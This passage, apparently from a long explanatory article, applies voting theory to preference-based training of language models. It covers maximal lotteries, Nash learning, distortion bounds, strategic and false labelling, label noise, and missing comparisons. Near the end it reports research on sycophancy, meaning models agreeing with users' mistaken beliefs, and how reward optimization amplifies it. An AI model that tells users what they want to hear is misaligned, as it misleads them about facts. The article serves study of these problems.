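| Play A | 0 | +1 | −7 |
| Play B | −1 | 0 | +3 |
| Play C | +7 | −3 | 0 |

A player who always chooses A loses by seven votes to an opponent who chooses C. Choosing each response a third of the time does better, but still loses to C by an average of 1.33 votes. The maximal lottery plays A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11, and it breaks even against every response:

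against A: 7/11 × (−1) + 1/11 × 7 = 0

against B: 3/11 × 1 + 1/11 × (−3) = 0

against C: 3/11 × (−7) + 7/11 × 3 = 0

In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. B gets the most because its only defeat is by one vote. The same calculation for Oakland's 2022 school board race gives Hutchinson 66%, Manigo 28% and Resnick 5%.

The lottery's result can change sharply when a contest is close. If 25 of the voters who preferred Manigo to Hutchinson had preferred Hutchinson instead, he would have been the Condorcet winner and the lottery would have given him 100%. In a small dataset, a few unusual annotators could cause a similar change.

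In Alaska's special election for the US House, a maximal lottery would choose Begich every time because he was the Condorcet winner, so it is not a form of proportional representation. Xiao and colleagues propose a target that gives each group of annotators a share of the answers in proportion to its size. They approximate it by the share of people who rank each response first, which on Alaska's ballots would be about 40% for Peltola, 31% for Palin and 29% for Begich. That target needs only first choices, so short rankings do not affect it, but it ignores broad second-choice support. Standard training does not generally reach it either.

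### Nash learning

A language model has too many possible responses for a payoff table. Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, approximates the game with a preference model, which reads two responses and predicts how likely a person is to prefer one to the other. The aim is to find a policy π that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent π′:

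maximize over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

Here P is the chance that a person prefers a response from π to one from π′. In practice, training compares responses from versions of the same language model and favors the ones that win. As in standard training, a KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that, without the penalty, the solution is a maximal lottery. This holds even if annotators with no preference must choose a response, as long as they choose at random. That requirement is another reason to shuffle the order of the responses.

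Exact copies of a response do not affect a maximal lottery, but according to Halpern and colleagues, near-copies can, no matter how similar they are to the original. This method therefore does not remove the problem of duplicates.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 2, a Google language model with about 2 billion parameters. They generated 2,048 comparisons from artificial populations and trained the model to name a favorite color. They trained one copy with a reward model and standard reinforcement learning, and another with Self-Play Preference Optimization, a method related to Nash learning.

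| Preferences in the data | Standard training | Self-play training |
|---|---|---|
| Three colors, blue the Condorcet winner | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
| Red and blue only, blue preferred 3 to 2 | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| Three colors in a cycle | Green every time | Each color about a third of the time |

The top row uses the five people from the color example. Green won the cycle under standard training by chance. These results show that the rules can still produce different outcomes when used to train a real language model. But the answers were single words, and each pair of colors had hundreds of comparisons, so the test does not show whether self-play improves long answers when data are sparse.

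### Limits on lost welfare

These methods can also be judged by how much value people get from the answers on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses a measure from voting theory called distortion, which is the highest possible average value divided by the average value a method achieves, in the worst case that fits the data. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while 3 means people might get only a third of the value they could have had.

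In the analysis, each response has a value between 0 and 1 for each person. People compare responses according to the Bradley-Terry model, with score differences equal to η times the difference in value. A larger η means that people more consistently choose the response they prefer.

For example, suppose 55% of people value A at 0.3 and B at 0, while the other 45% value B at 1 and A at 0. With η = 10, A wins 52.4% of the comparisons, but B's average value is 0.45, which is 2.7 times A's average of 0.165. If η doubles, A still wins 52.4% of the comparisons when the first group values it at only 0.15, and the ratio doubles to about 5.5.

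Choosing B instead is risky, because A would also win 52.4% of the time if everybody valued A at about 0.01 and B at 0. One comparison per person is not enough to tell the two populations apart.

Halpern and colleagues summarize the limits for large η:

| Method | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| Any method that sees one comparison per person | At least about η/2 |
| Nash learning | At most about η/2 |
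| Standard training without a KL penalty | At least about η and at most a multiple of η² |

Nash learning therefore has the best guarantee possible with this kind of data. The guarantee also holds with a KL penalty, if Nash learning is compared with policies that stay equally close to the starting model. These guarantees cover the worst case, so a method with a weaker one can still do as well on ordinary data. In the example with A and B, Nash learning and standard training both choose A.

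*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, defends standard training, calling it "a decent utilitarian aligner" in its subtitle. One of the colleagues, Nika Haghtalab, also worked on the original analysis. The reply notes that the original found distortion under standard training could grow exponentially with the Bradley-Terry parameter. The new paper analyzes training with reward clipping, which limits how extreme a score can be.

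Preference training could plausibly go wrong when the responses in the training pairs differ from those the model produces before that training, because a response's Borda score depends on which other responses it is compared with. Developers can reduce this mismatch by collecting comparisons of responses from the model they are about to fine-tune.

A method that does well on average can still do poorly for one group. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a variant of Nash learning that extends the guarantee to every group on a list chosen in advance, even if the groups overlap, though small groups need more data. In tests on people's coffee ratings and on ratings generated by a language model, the variant had lower distortion than ordinary Nash learning in every group.

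### When the reward model contradicts everyone

The answer-length example showed that a reward model can reverse a unanimous preference. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that this can happen with a linear reward model, which scores an answer by adding up fixed features with adjustable weights. Their proof assumes that every annotator has compared every pair, so missing data are not the cause.

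Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with an example that needs only one annotator. With specific numbers, it looks like this:

| Response | Features | Value to the annotator (weights 0.5 and 1) | Fitted score (weights 0.998 and 0.056) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.1, 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

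The annotator prefers C to B, but the fitted scores rank B above C. In the example, the squares of the weights must add up to 1, which limits their overall size. A differs from B and C mostly in the first feature, so the fit improves most when nearly all the weight goes there. B and C differ so little that ranking them in the wrong order barely worsens the fit.

Real training may have no such limit, but disagreement among annotators has a similar effect. If they disagree about many pairs, scoring those responses far apart raises the loss whichever one scores higher, so the weights stay small. The fit then depends mostly on the comparisons that affect the loss most, and the model can rank two slightly different responses in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees which is better.

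Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem persists in more flexible models, both when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree and when it comes from a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width above one and limited weights. But their examples need more responses as the model becomes more flexible. For polynomials, they use eight responses at degree 2 and 112 at degree 10, and the annotators disagree about every pair except one. A large reward model may therefore avoid the problem on a single prompt.

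They also find conditions under which a linear model respects unanimity, even for pairs that nobody compared. The differences between paired responses must cover all directions in the feature space evenly, and must all have the same length. If the lengths vary, the guarantee can fail, but developers can rescale the differences to equal length before computing the loss. Ordinary datasets, however, will not cover all directions evenly. Even with perfect coverage, the scores may not follow the majority's order.

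Hollender and Kraiczy suggest using this result when the "voters" are written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, instead of people. That makes sense because a few principles will often all agree, which hundreds of annotators rarely do. For example, a response that is both less helpful and more harmful than another should never get a higher score.

Ge and colleagues showed that linear models trained on majority labels can still violate unanimity. They propose replacing the loss with a search that ranks responses by head-to-head wins as far as a linear model allows, and never reverses a unanimous preference. But the search is not differentiable, as An and colleagues note, so it does not fit easily into the gradient-based training that language models use.

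### When comparisons are missing

The proof for majority labels requires a label for every pair. Soft Kemeny accepts any mix of pairs, but it minimizes contradictions only among the labels the developer has. Computing a maximal lottery requires the margin between every two responses, and Nash learning fills in missing margins with the preference model's predictions. The welfare limits assume the developer knows what share of people prefer each response in every pair.

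The cycle of 23 voters shows how much one missing comparison can matter. The table shows what happens if nobody compares C with A, the contest with the widest margin:

| Method | With all three contests | Without the contest between A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley-Terry fit | C first | A first |
| Majority labels | Three-way tie | A first |
| Kemeny rule | B first | A first |
| Maximal lottery | B 64%, A 27%, C 9% | A at least 75% |

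The last row counts the missing contest as a tie. If a preference model instead inferred that A would beat C, because A beats B and B beats C, the lottery would choose A every time. The methods disagree about the winner when the data is complete, but they all favor A when the contest between A and C is missing, even though A lost that contest. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that missing data is harmless.

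Another approach predicts each person's missing choices before the vote. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) trains a small set of shared scoring functions and combines them using weights specific to each annotator, which gives each annotator a personal reward model. Freedman cites work in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a new person's weights. When a user asks a question, the language model generates several answers, each annotator's reward model ranks them all, and a voting rule picks one.

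Every ballot is then complete, and the developer can change the rule without retraining the model. Freedman mainly uses IRV, because near-duplicate answers do not split the vote under it, and compares it with the Copeland rule, the Borda count and plurality. In a small trial with simulated annotators, the choice of rule could change the outcome substantially. The drawbacks are that every answer requires extra computation and that the method relies on predictions. Much like the methods for completing short ballots, the personal models fill gaps based on the assumption that people with similar recorded choices would also agree on the rest.

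Collecting the missing comparison is safer when there are few responses. Three responses form only three pairs, so one annotator who ranks all three covers every pair. If a prompt has only two responses, the rules all give the same result for it because they all follow the majority. Other voting rules are therefore worth using mainly for prompts with at least three responses, several annotators and real disagreement.

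## When people rank strategically

Disagreement also gives people a reason to misstate their preferences. Someone who expects a close result may do better with a false ranking than with an honest one. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every rule for picking one winner from ranked ballots sometimes rewards a false ranking, unless fewer than three options can win or a single voter always decides the result. But rules differ in which false rankings they reward, and how often.

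### Three kinds of false ranking

Suppose three voters rank A first, B second and C third, while two voters rank B first, A second and C third. With 3, 2 and 1 points for the three places, A wins a Borda count by 13 points to 12. The two B supporters might try leaving A off their ballots and naming only B. Whether that works depends on the completion convention:

| Convention | B's lead over A on an honest B ballot | B's lead over A on a ballot naming only B | Result if both name only B |
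|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 1 | 3 | B wins, 12 to 9 |
| Averaged | 1 | 1.5 | A and B tie, 12 to 12 |
| Modified | 1 | 1 | A wins, 9 to 8 |

They could also rank A last, which voting theorists call burying. The ballots are then complete, so the convention makes no difference. If both rank B first, C second and A last, B wins by 12 points to 11, although three of the five voters prefer A to B.

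Voters can also rank an acceptable candidate above their favorite, which is known as compromising. In Alaska's special election of August 2022, 34,155 people ranked Palin first and Begich second, and Peltola won. If 2,589 of them had ranked Begich first, IRV would have eliminated Palin instead of Begich, and Begich would then have beaten Peltola, giving those voters their second choice instead of their last.

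| Rule | Can leaving a rival off help a favorite? | Can burying a rival help a favorite? | Can compromising help a second choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes |
| IRV | No | No | Yes |
| Untreated Borda | Yes, a lot | Yes | Yes |
| Averaged Borda | Yes, a little | Yes | Yes |
| Modified Borda | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copeland rule | Yes, by creating a cycle | Yes, by creating a cycle | Only if there is no Condorcet winner |

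Under IRV, a voter's lower choices count only after the favorite is eliminated, so changing them cannot help the favorite. Under the Copeland rule, changing them can help. Begich was the Condorcet winner in Alaska, so the Copeland rule would have elected him. But if about 18,800 of the 47,407 people who ranked Peltola first and Begich second had moved Palin up to second, Palin would have beaten Begich head-to-head. The three candidates would then have formed a cycle, and the Copeland rule would have given a three-way tie.

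Burying can also backfire. In an averaged Borda count of the same election, each of those voters who buried Begich would have moved one point from Begich to Palin without adding any to Peltola's total. After about 22,200 such changes, Palin, whom these voters had left for last, would have won. Peltola could not have won this way, because Palin would have overtaken Peltola before Begich fell behind Peltola.

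### How often a false ranking could work

Fox and Bruyns searched their 421 American elections for cases where leaving candidates off or compromising could have changed a Borda result. For each losing candidate, their program took every ballot that ranked that candidate above the winner and deleted the winner and everyone ranked below the winner. If the losing candidate then came first, the election counted as vulnerable. If a third candidate came first instead, they looked for a smaller group of voters or a different cut that would work. To test for compromising, they ran a similar search that moved the losing candidate to the top of those ballots.

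| Version of the Borda count | Leaving candidates off could change the winner | Compromising could change the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 46.6% | 10.0% |
| Averaged | 22.3% | 13.8% |
| Modified | 0% | 20.4% |
| Averaged, with 16, 11, 7, 4, 2, 1 points | 17.8% | 16.6% |
| Averaged, with 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 points | 12.1% | 17.6% |

The first column corresponds to about 196 elections for the untreated count and 94 for the averaged one. One of the 94 is State House District 6, where Flora won the averaged count by 92.5 points, so Vance would have won if 186 of the 735 people who ranked Vance first and Flora second had ranked only Vance.

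None of the versions resists both strategies well. Giving more weight to the top places makes leaving candidates off the ballot less effective, but it increases the reward for moving a second choice into first place. Fox and Bruyns suggest that the modified count is so open to compromising because it awards fewer points, which leaves smaller margins to overturn.

The modified count also penalizes honest voters who stop early. With five candidates, a full ballot awards 15 points, while a ballot with three names awards only 6. A voter with one favorite and no other opinion gives that candidate a one-point lead over each of the others, compared with 2.5 points under the averaged count. The voter can increase the lead over the main rival to four points by listing three weak candidates in second, third and fourth place. The rule therefore removes the reward for short ballots but rewards padding,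 which is a form of burying. Fox and Bruyns did not measure how often burying could have changed a result, so the zero in the table does not mean that the modified count is safe.

IRV was vulnerable less often. Graham-Squire and McCune found that compromising could have changed the result in about 4% of 182 elections, none of which had a majority winner on first choices. Fox and Bruyns's 421 elections include 228 with such a winner, where compromising cannot change an IRV result, so comparing the percentages understates the gap.

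All these figures describe what could have worked if the right voters had known how everyone else would vote and acted together. In the 2021 Minneapolis council race, Yusra Arab would have won an averaged Borda count by 949 points over Cam Gordon. Gordon could have won if 950 voters from a particular group of 1,589 had moved him to first place. But the voters in that group had different favorites, and many had ranked Gordon third. Fox and Bruyns doubt anyone could have organized them.

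### What a single voter stands to gain

A voter deciding alone does not know the result in advance and can change only one ballot. Eggers and Nowacki, in *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?*, measured such a voter's incentive to vote strategically. Using the preferences of about 220,000 voters from 160 election surveys, they calculated which ballot had the best expected result for each voter and how much better it was than an honest one. They did this for both plurality and IRV, varying how accurately voters could predict the result and how many other people voted strategically.

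If voters could predict the result fairly well and few others were strategic, the average gain from voting strategically was about five times as large under plurality as under IRV. The gap widened as predictions became less accurate and strategic voting more common. But when voters had accurate predictions and everyone else was honest, more of them could gain under IRV than under plurality, although each gained less. Those opportunities mostly disappeared under less favorable assumptions.

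*The Strategy of Single Transferable Vote* (Carrasco, McLennan and colleagues, 2025) also found IRV less open to manipulation than plurality and the other systems it compared. Under IRV, most opportunities to manipulate the result arose when three candidates remained, as in the Alaska example. Both studies measure incentives, so they do not show how many people misstate their preferences.

### Borda counts in Kiribati, Nauru and Slovenia

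The clearest case of strategic ranking comes from Kiribati, a Pacific island country whose parliament used a Borda count to choose up to four candidates for president. Each member ranked four names, worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the public then chose among the top four. Reilly (2002), in *Social Choice in the South Seas*, gives the votes from 1991, when the first president had reached the limit of three terms:

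| Candidate | Group | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teatao Teannaki | Government | 16 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 78 |
| Roniti Teiwaki | Waaki ae Boou | 12 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 69 |
| Boanareke Boanareke | Government | 0 | 14 | 13 | 0 | 68 |
| Beniamina Tinga | Waaki ae Boou | 0 | 11 | 13 | 4 | 63 |
| Teburoro Tito | Opposition | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 53 |
| Matakite Bamatang | Opposition | 0 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 32 |
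| Tabwea Teitiniman | Reitan Kiribati | 0 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 25 |
| Tewareka Tentoa | Reitan Kiribati | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 22 |

The government and a group of independents, Waaki ae Boou, had agreed to exchange preferences. Judging by the totals, most of their members seem to have ranked their own leader first, the two groups' minor candidates second and third, and the other group's leader fourth. This kept Tito and Tentoa, two of the country's more popular politicians, off the national ballot. Boanareke and Tinga won places on it without any first-choice votes, then went home to their islands and did not campaign. Together they received less than 10% of the public vote, and Teannaki became president. Kiribati stopped using the Borda count in 2002.

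Only 41 members voted, and they knew the candidates, the rule and one another's loyalties. Reilly argues that voters in a mass election would find it much harder to gather that information and coordinate.

Nauru, another Pacific island country, has used the harmonic rule (1, 1/2, 1/3 of a point and so on) for general elections since 1971. Voters must rank every candidate, so they cannot leave a rival off. The points also make burying less effective. With ten candidates, moving a rival from second place to last takes away 0.4 of a first-choice vote, compared with 0.8 under Borda's evenly spaced points. But compromising is more effective, because moving a candidate from second place to first adds 0.5 instead of 0.1. Reilly found no evidence of damaging strategic voting in Nauru, but hardly any evidence against it, because almost nobody had studied the elections.

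Slovenia used a Borda count to elect the two members of parliament who represent its Italian and Hungarian minorities. An earlier version of its *National Assembly Elections Act* gave a first choice as many points as there were candidates, and one point less for each later place. By February 2024, the *National Assembly Election Act* instead gave each seat to the candidate with the most votes, and ODIHR (2026), Europe's main election-monitoring office, confirms that both seats now use plurality.

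Only about 42% of voters in Slovenia's Borda elections ranked a second candidate. If unranked candidates got no points, naming only a favorite was a good strategy, so the low figure may reflect strategic voting. But about 30% of voters in Alaska's special election also named only one candidate, and under IRV that could not help their favorite. Some Slovenian voters may likewise have had no second choice.

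### When annotators have a motive

Annotators who compare pairs to train a reward model have some of the same incentives as voters under the Borda count, because an idealized Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda scores. In the five-voter example, the two B supporters could bury A by labeling C as better than A. A's average share of wins would then fall from 80% to 60%, while B's would stay at 70%, so the fit would rank B first. Using the majority label for each pair would keep A first, since A would still win both of its contests by 3 to 2.

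Annotators have reason to mislabel answers to sway the result only if they care about it. Hired annotators usually have little at stake in how a chatbot answers strangers, and their pay probably matters more to them. Payment can still distort their answers, though not in favor of a particular outcome. If a company pays for agreement, annotators do best by guessing what others will choose, which makes opinions look more uniform than they are. Payment per comparison rewards speed, which can lead to careless answers.

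Users, campaign groups and participants in public consultations have more reason to care about the outcome. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of labelers who misreport their preferences to reinforce narratives they favor. Separate research studies people who deliberately corrupt part of a dataset.

An annotation project can be closer in size to Kiribati's parliament than to a mass election. OpenAI had about 40 annotators for InstructGPT, so each could influence a noticeable share of the data. But they had no fixed list of candidates. An annotator who sees new responses every time cannot easily work out which one is the main rival, but can follow a simple policy, such as marking down every answer with a certain political slant. Compromising depends on knowing which options are likely to win, so hiding other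 people's labels and any running results makes it harder. Hiding this information does little to stop a person from exaggerating a dislike.

### Training that resists false labels

Kleine Buening and colleagues call a training method strategyproof if no labeler can gain by misreporting their preferences. They assume each labeler values a response as a weighted sum of its features, using their own weights, and that the developer wants the highest average value across all labelers.

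They use an example with two labelers to show how a labeler can benefit from giving false labels. Suppose the features are detail and warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on both, while response B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. Labeler 1 cares only about detail, and labeler 2 cares only about warmth.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| True value to labeler 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| True value to labeler 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
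| True total | 1 | 0.75 |
| Value to labeler 1 after pretending to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total the developer sees | 0.5 | 0.75 |

With honest labels, a method that maximizes the total picks A. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, the method picks B instead, and labeler 1 gains 0.25 while labeler 2 loses 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one such labeler among any number can reduce the value of the trained model to almost nothing. In that case, the labeler exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

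If a method is strategyproof, meaning no labeler can ever gain by misreporting their preferences, then with *k* labelers it achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average value in the worst case. The proof treats training as an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that the method must either obey one fixed labeler or always choose between the same two responses. If it obeys one of 40 labelers, it may pick a response worth 1 to that person and nothing to the other 39, even if another response is worth almost 1 to that person and 1 to everyone else. If it is limited to two responses, it cannot choose a third, even if everyone prefers it.

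These are worst cases, and the loss is smaller if labelers mostly agree. But labelers who agree also have little reason to misreport. The loss from strategyproof training is therefore largest when labelers disagree, which is also when a developer would most want it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that estimates each labeler's weights separately and takes the median, or middle value, for each feature. Suppose three people weight detail at 1, 2 and 3. If the third reports 300 instead, the average jumps from 2 to 101, but the median stays at 2. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method then chooses the policy that does best under the least favorable weights consistent with the data.

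This limits what a labeler can gain by misreporting, and the limit shrinks as people label more comparisons. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per person roughly halves the limit, provided the comparisons cover the full range of behavior the model could learn. Such broad coverage is needed because a false report could push the model toward any policy, whereas ordinary guarantees only require good coverage of the best policy.

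If everyone is honest, the loss from using the median has an upper limit with two parts. The first shrinks as the number of labelers grows. The second comes from errors in estimating each person's weights, and it grows in proportion to the number of labelers unless each one labels more. To keep the second part constant when the number of labelers doubles, each labeler must make about four times as many comparisons. That is a lot to ask of volunteers in a public consultation, who are the group most likely to have a motive to rank strategically.

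The guarantees also require that the model can adjust the average level of each feature independently. This is doubtful for real answers, since adding detail usually makes an answer longer. Taking the median can also discard a minority's strong preferences. If 60% of labelers give warmth no weight and 40% give it a large weight, the median weight is zero.

Labelers can also be paid in a way that makes honesty their best choice. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite several methods that do this, but they consider payments impractical in many real applications. Another method they cite gives more weight over time to the labelers who prove most accurate, which suits questions with a correct answer better than questions of taste.

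### Signs of strategy in the data

The voting rule gives a first clue to whether short ballots are strategic. Vance's supporters in District 6 had nothing to gain under IRV from naming only Vance, so they probably didn't do it strategically unless they misunderstood the count. Strategy would be a more likely explanation for the same ballots under a Borda count that didn't adjust for short ballots.

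It also matters which options people leave out. People who are indifferent or tired tend to skip obscure or mediocre options, while a strategic person has a reason to leave out the strongest rival and still rank weaker ones. But on a single ballot, sincere dislike of that rival looks the same. In Kiribati, the evidence of strategy came from the overall pattern of votes, the known agreement between the groups, and the minor candidates' failure to campaign.

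Developers can run tests that election officials cannot:

- Show the same two responses with and without the annotator's likely favorite. If someone ranks A above C when B is absent but C above A when B is present, they may be burying A to help B.
- Tell a random half of the annotators that their labels will train a public model, and the other half that the labels are for practice. If the first half ranks strong rivals last more often, their tastes cannot explain the difference, apart from chance. The practice group needs to learn the truth afterward.
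- Ask people who stopped early to rank the rest, as in the test of whether gaps are random. Clear preferences count against indifference, although a strategic person may lie again.

The first test can mislead, because a third response sometimes changes how people see the other two. The second can show that some people in the group ranked strategically, but not which people.

No test of the labels alone can catch a person who lies consistently. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, a strategic labeler chooses a false set of weights and judges every pair by them. The labels follow the same pattern as those of an honest person with those weights, so the strategic labeler would pass repeated comparisons and attention checks as easily as anyone else.

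## How far gaps and errors reach the trained model

Some false labels pass every check, so a developer also needs to know how much faults in the data change the trained model. That depends on how strongly fine-tuning responds to the scores, and on whether the errors cancel out or all favor the same answers.

### How fine-tuning enlarges a small lead

In the ideal case, fine-tuning multiplies the odds of producing one response instead of another by exp(β × the difference in their scores), where β is the strength of optimization. The damage from scoring the wrong response higher therefore depends on β.

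The ballots from Alaska's State House District 6 show how much a completion convention can matter at this stage. If the developer leaves out pairs of unranked candidates, the Bradley-Terry fit puts Flora 0.116 points ahead of Vance. If each such pair counts as a tie, the lead is only 0.0136. Suppose the two candidates were responses that the starting model produced equally often:

| β | Change in the odds, lead of 0.116 | Flora's share of the answers | Change in the odds, lead of 0.0136 | Flora's share of the answers |
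|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.12 | 53% | × 1.01 | 50% |
| 10 | × 3.2 | 76% | × 1.15 | 53% |
| 50 | × 330 | 99.7% | × 2.0 | 66% |

Both conventions favor Flora, although 53.2% of the voters with a recorded preference between the two chose Vance. The mistake is small by an ordinary measure of quality, because if those voters compared the two responses, the wrong one would get 46.8% of the votes instead of 53.2%. But with β = 50 and the larger lead, the trained model would almost always give the response that the majority rejected.

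That hardly matters if the two responses are different wordings of a correct answer, but it matters a great deal if they take opposite sides of a moral or political question, because one side then gets nearly all the answers. The scores look the same in both cases, since two firm camps of similar size produce the same small lead as general indifference. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) found in a controlled experiment that training on averaged preferences systematically underserved minority groups.

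### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose a share p of people prefer A to B, and a share ε of all labels get flipped at random. The share of labels favoring A is then

(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

If 90% of people prefer A to B and 20% of labels flip at random, A wins 74% of the comparisons. The fitted gap between their scores falls from 2.20 to 1.05, but A stays ahead. With enough data, randomly flipping fewer than half the labels never reverses a majority. It also shrinks all the differences between Borda scores by the same factor, so an idealized fit still ranks the options in the same order.

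Experiments with real reward models mostly agree with this. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, and randomly swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to half of the pairs. Swapping 16.3% of the pairs halved the average score gap for DeBERTa, a small text-reading model. Halving the gap for Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, took swaps in 32.6% of the pairs. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half of the training labels with random ones. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models where guessing would score about 50%, fell from 84.3% to 75.7%.

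Random noise can still introduce a bias. When *Aligning to Illusions* swapped half of the pairs, the labels no longer contained any information about quality, but the correlation between the scores and response length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. A model may rely on surface features when it has little to learn from its labels.

Errors in one direction are more harmful than random errors. If 60% of people prefer A and 20% of all labels flip at random, A still wins 56% of the comparisons. If instead only A's supporters make mistakes, with 20% of them marking B, A's share falls to 48% and B wins. The second dataset has fewer wrong labels (12% instead of 20%) but gives the wrong result, and collecting more labels of the same kind would only make that result look more certain.

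Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that working conditions could cause such errors. Annotators under prolonged strain might drift toward the same kind of answer, and checks based on agreement would miss the drift because the annotators would still agree with each other. They present this as a hypothesis to test and do not claim to have found it in any particular model.

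Errors can also cluster in certain kinds of pairs. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, flipped labels according to features of the text, such as length. Their program flipped every pair whose features crossed a threshold, so some kinds of pairs had only wrong labels. They then trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, with ordinary DPO:

| Labels flipped | HH_Golden: accuracy | HH_Golden: win rate | UltraFeedback: accuracy | UltraFeedback: win rate |
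|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 87% | 68.2% | 67% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 34% | 61.8% | 60% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 30% | 58.6% | 56% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 21% | 55.4% | 65% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 27% | 51.9% | 64% |

Accuracy is the share of clean test pairs that the trained model puts in the right order. The win rate is how often another language model preferred the trained model's answers to those from before preference training, with ties counting as half. On HH_Golden, flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only five points, but the model's answers became worse than they were before preference training. On UltraFeedback, the win rate recovered while accuracy fell almost to chance. A developer who checked only one of these measures could badly misjudge the damage.

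The collapse on HH_Golden may not be typical, because its chosen and rejected responses come from very different sources. The random-flip experiments also used different models and measures, so the figures do not show exactly how much worse clustered errors are.

Xu and colleagues can repair most of this damage by estimating how likely each label is to be wrong and adjusting the loss. With 40% of HH_Golden's labels flipped, their method still reached 98.8% accuracy and a 79% win rate. But they flipped the labels by a rule that a model could learn. A minority of labelers with consistent tastes about one kind of answer also produces a learnable pattern, so the method might treat their sincere labels as errors.

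### When an error affects only some topics

A bias in the labels can affect some prompts and not others. One example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

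They then had a language model generate N responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. A larger N made the chosen response more likely to agree with the user on the prompts where agreement scored higher, and less likely on the others. Averaging over all prompts would partly hide both effects.

Average scores do not always predict whether fine-tuning will make a behavior more or less common. Shapira and colleagues prove that a behavior becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(β × score) is higher among responses that show it than among those that don't. Suppose every correcting response scores 1, while 90% of the agreeing responses score 0 and the other 10% score 3, so the agreeing responses average only 0.3. If the starting model agrees half the time, fine-tuning with β = 0.5 lowers that to 45%, but β = 2 raises it to 85%. A few responses with mistakenly high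 scores can therefore do little harm when training is gentle (low β) and a lot when it is strong (high β).

### Missing and contested labels

When nobody has compared a pair, the reward model infers its order from other pairs, and a few labels can change the result. Suppose A beats C in 99 of 100 comparisons and B beats C in 98 of 100. If nothing else affects the scores, the model predicts that A beats B 67% of the time. Changing one label, so that A beats C only 98 times, lowers the prediction to 50%. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) shows that when preferences are nearly unanimous, a small error on one pair can shift the prediction for another by more than 20 times the size of the error.

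A reward model can lose some labels without losing much accuracy if the remaining labels are informative. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, which has four annotations for each comparison, to train reward models with wider score gaps between responses where the annotators agreed more. This method raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, and matched the ordinary fit's accuracy on that benchmark with about 30% fewer pairs.

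Removing careless users' data can even help. In a simulation, *Users as Annotators* (2025) kept the 80% of users who seemed most attentive, and DPO on this smaller dataset improved average reward scores by over 10%. But like deleting flawed labels, this filter may remove more people from some groups than from others.

Low agreement is a weaker reason to drop a label. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) compared reward models for chatbot engagement trained on pairs whose annotators all agreed with models trained on other pairs, and found the lower-agreement data useful too. It cautions that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter standards. The test set mattered more, because on test pairs with only one reviewer, the trained models looked hardly better than untrained ones. A developer therefore needs test pairs that several people have judged.

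None of these experiments removed labels in the pattern seen in District 6, where the people who stopped early had different preferences from those who continued. Their results are therefore reassuring about random gaps, but not about gaps that depend on people's preferences.

### Changing whose rankings count

A developer can also correct for an unrepresentative group of annotators by weighting their ratings differently. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) did this in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* by sortition, which selects a citizens' panel by lottery. They started with 1,394 people who had rated chatbot answers for PRISM, a public dataset that records each rater's background. The lottery drew panels of 145 that matched US adults on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion.

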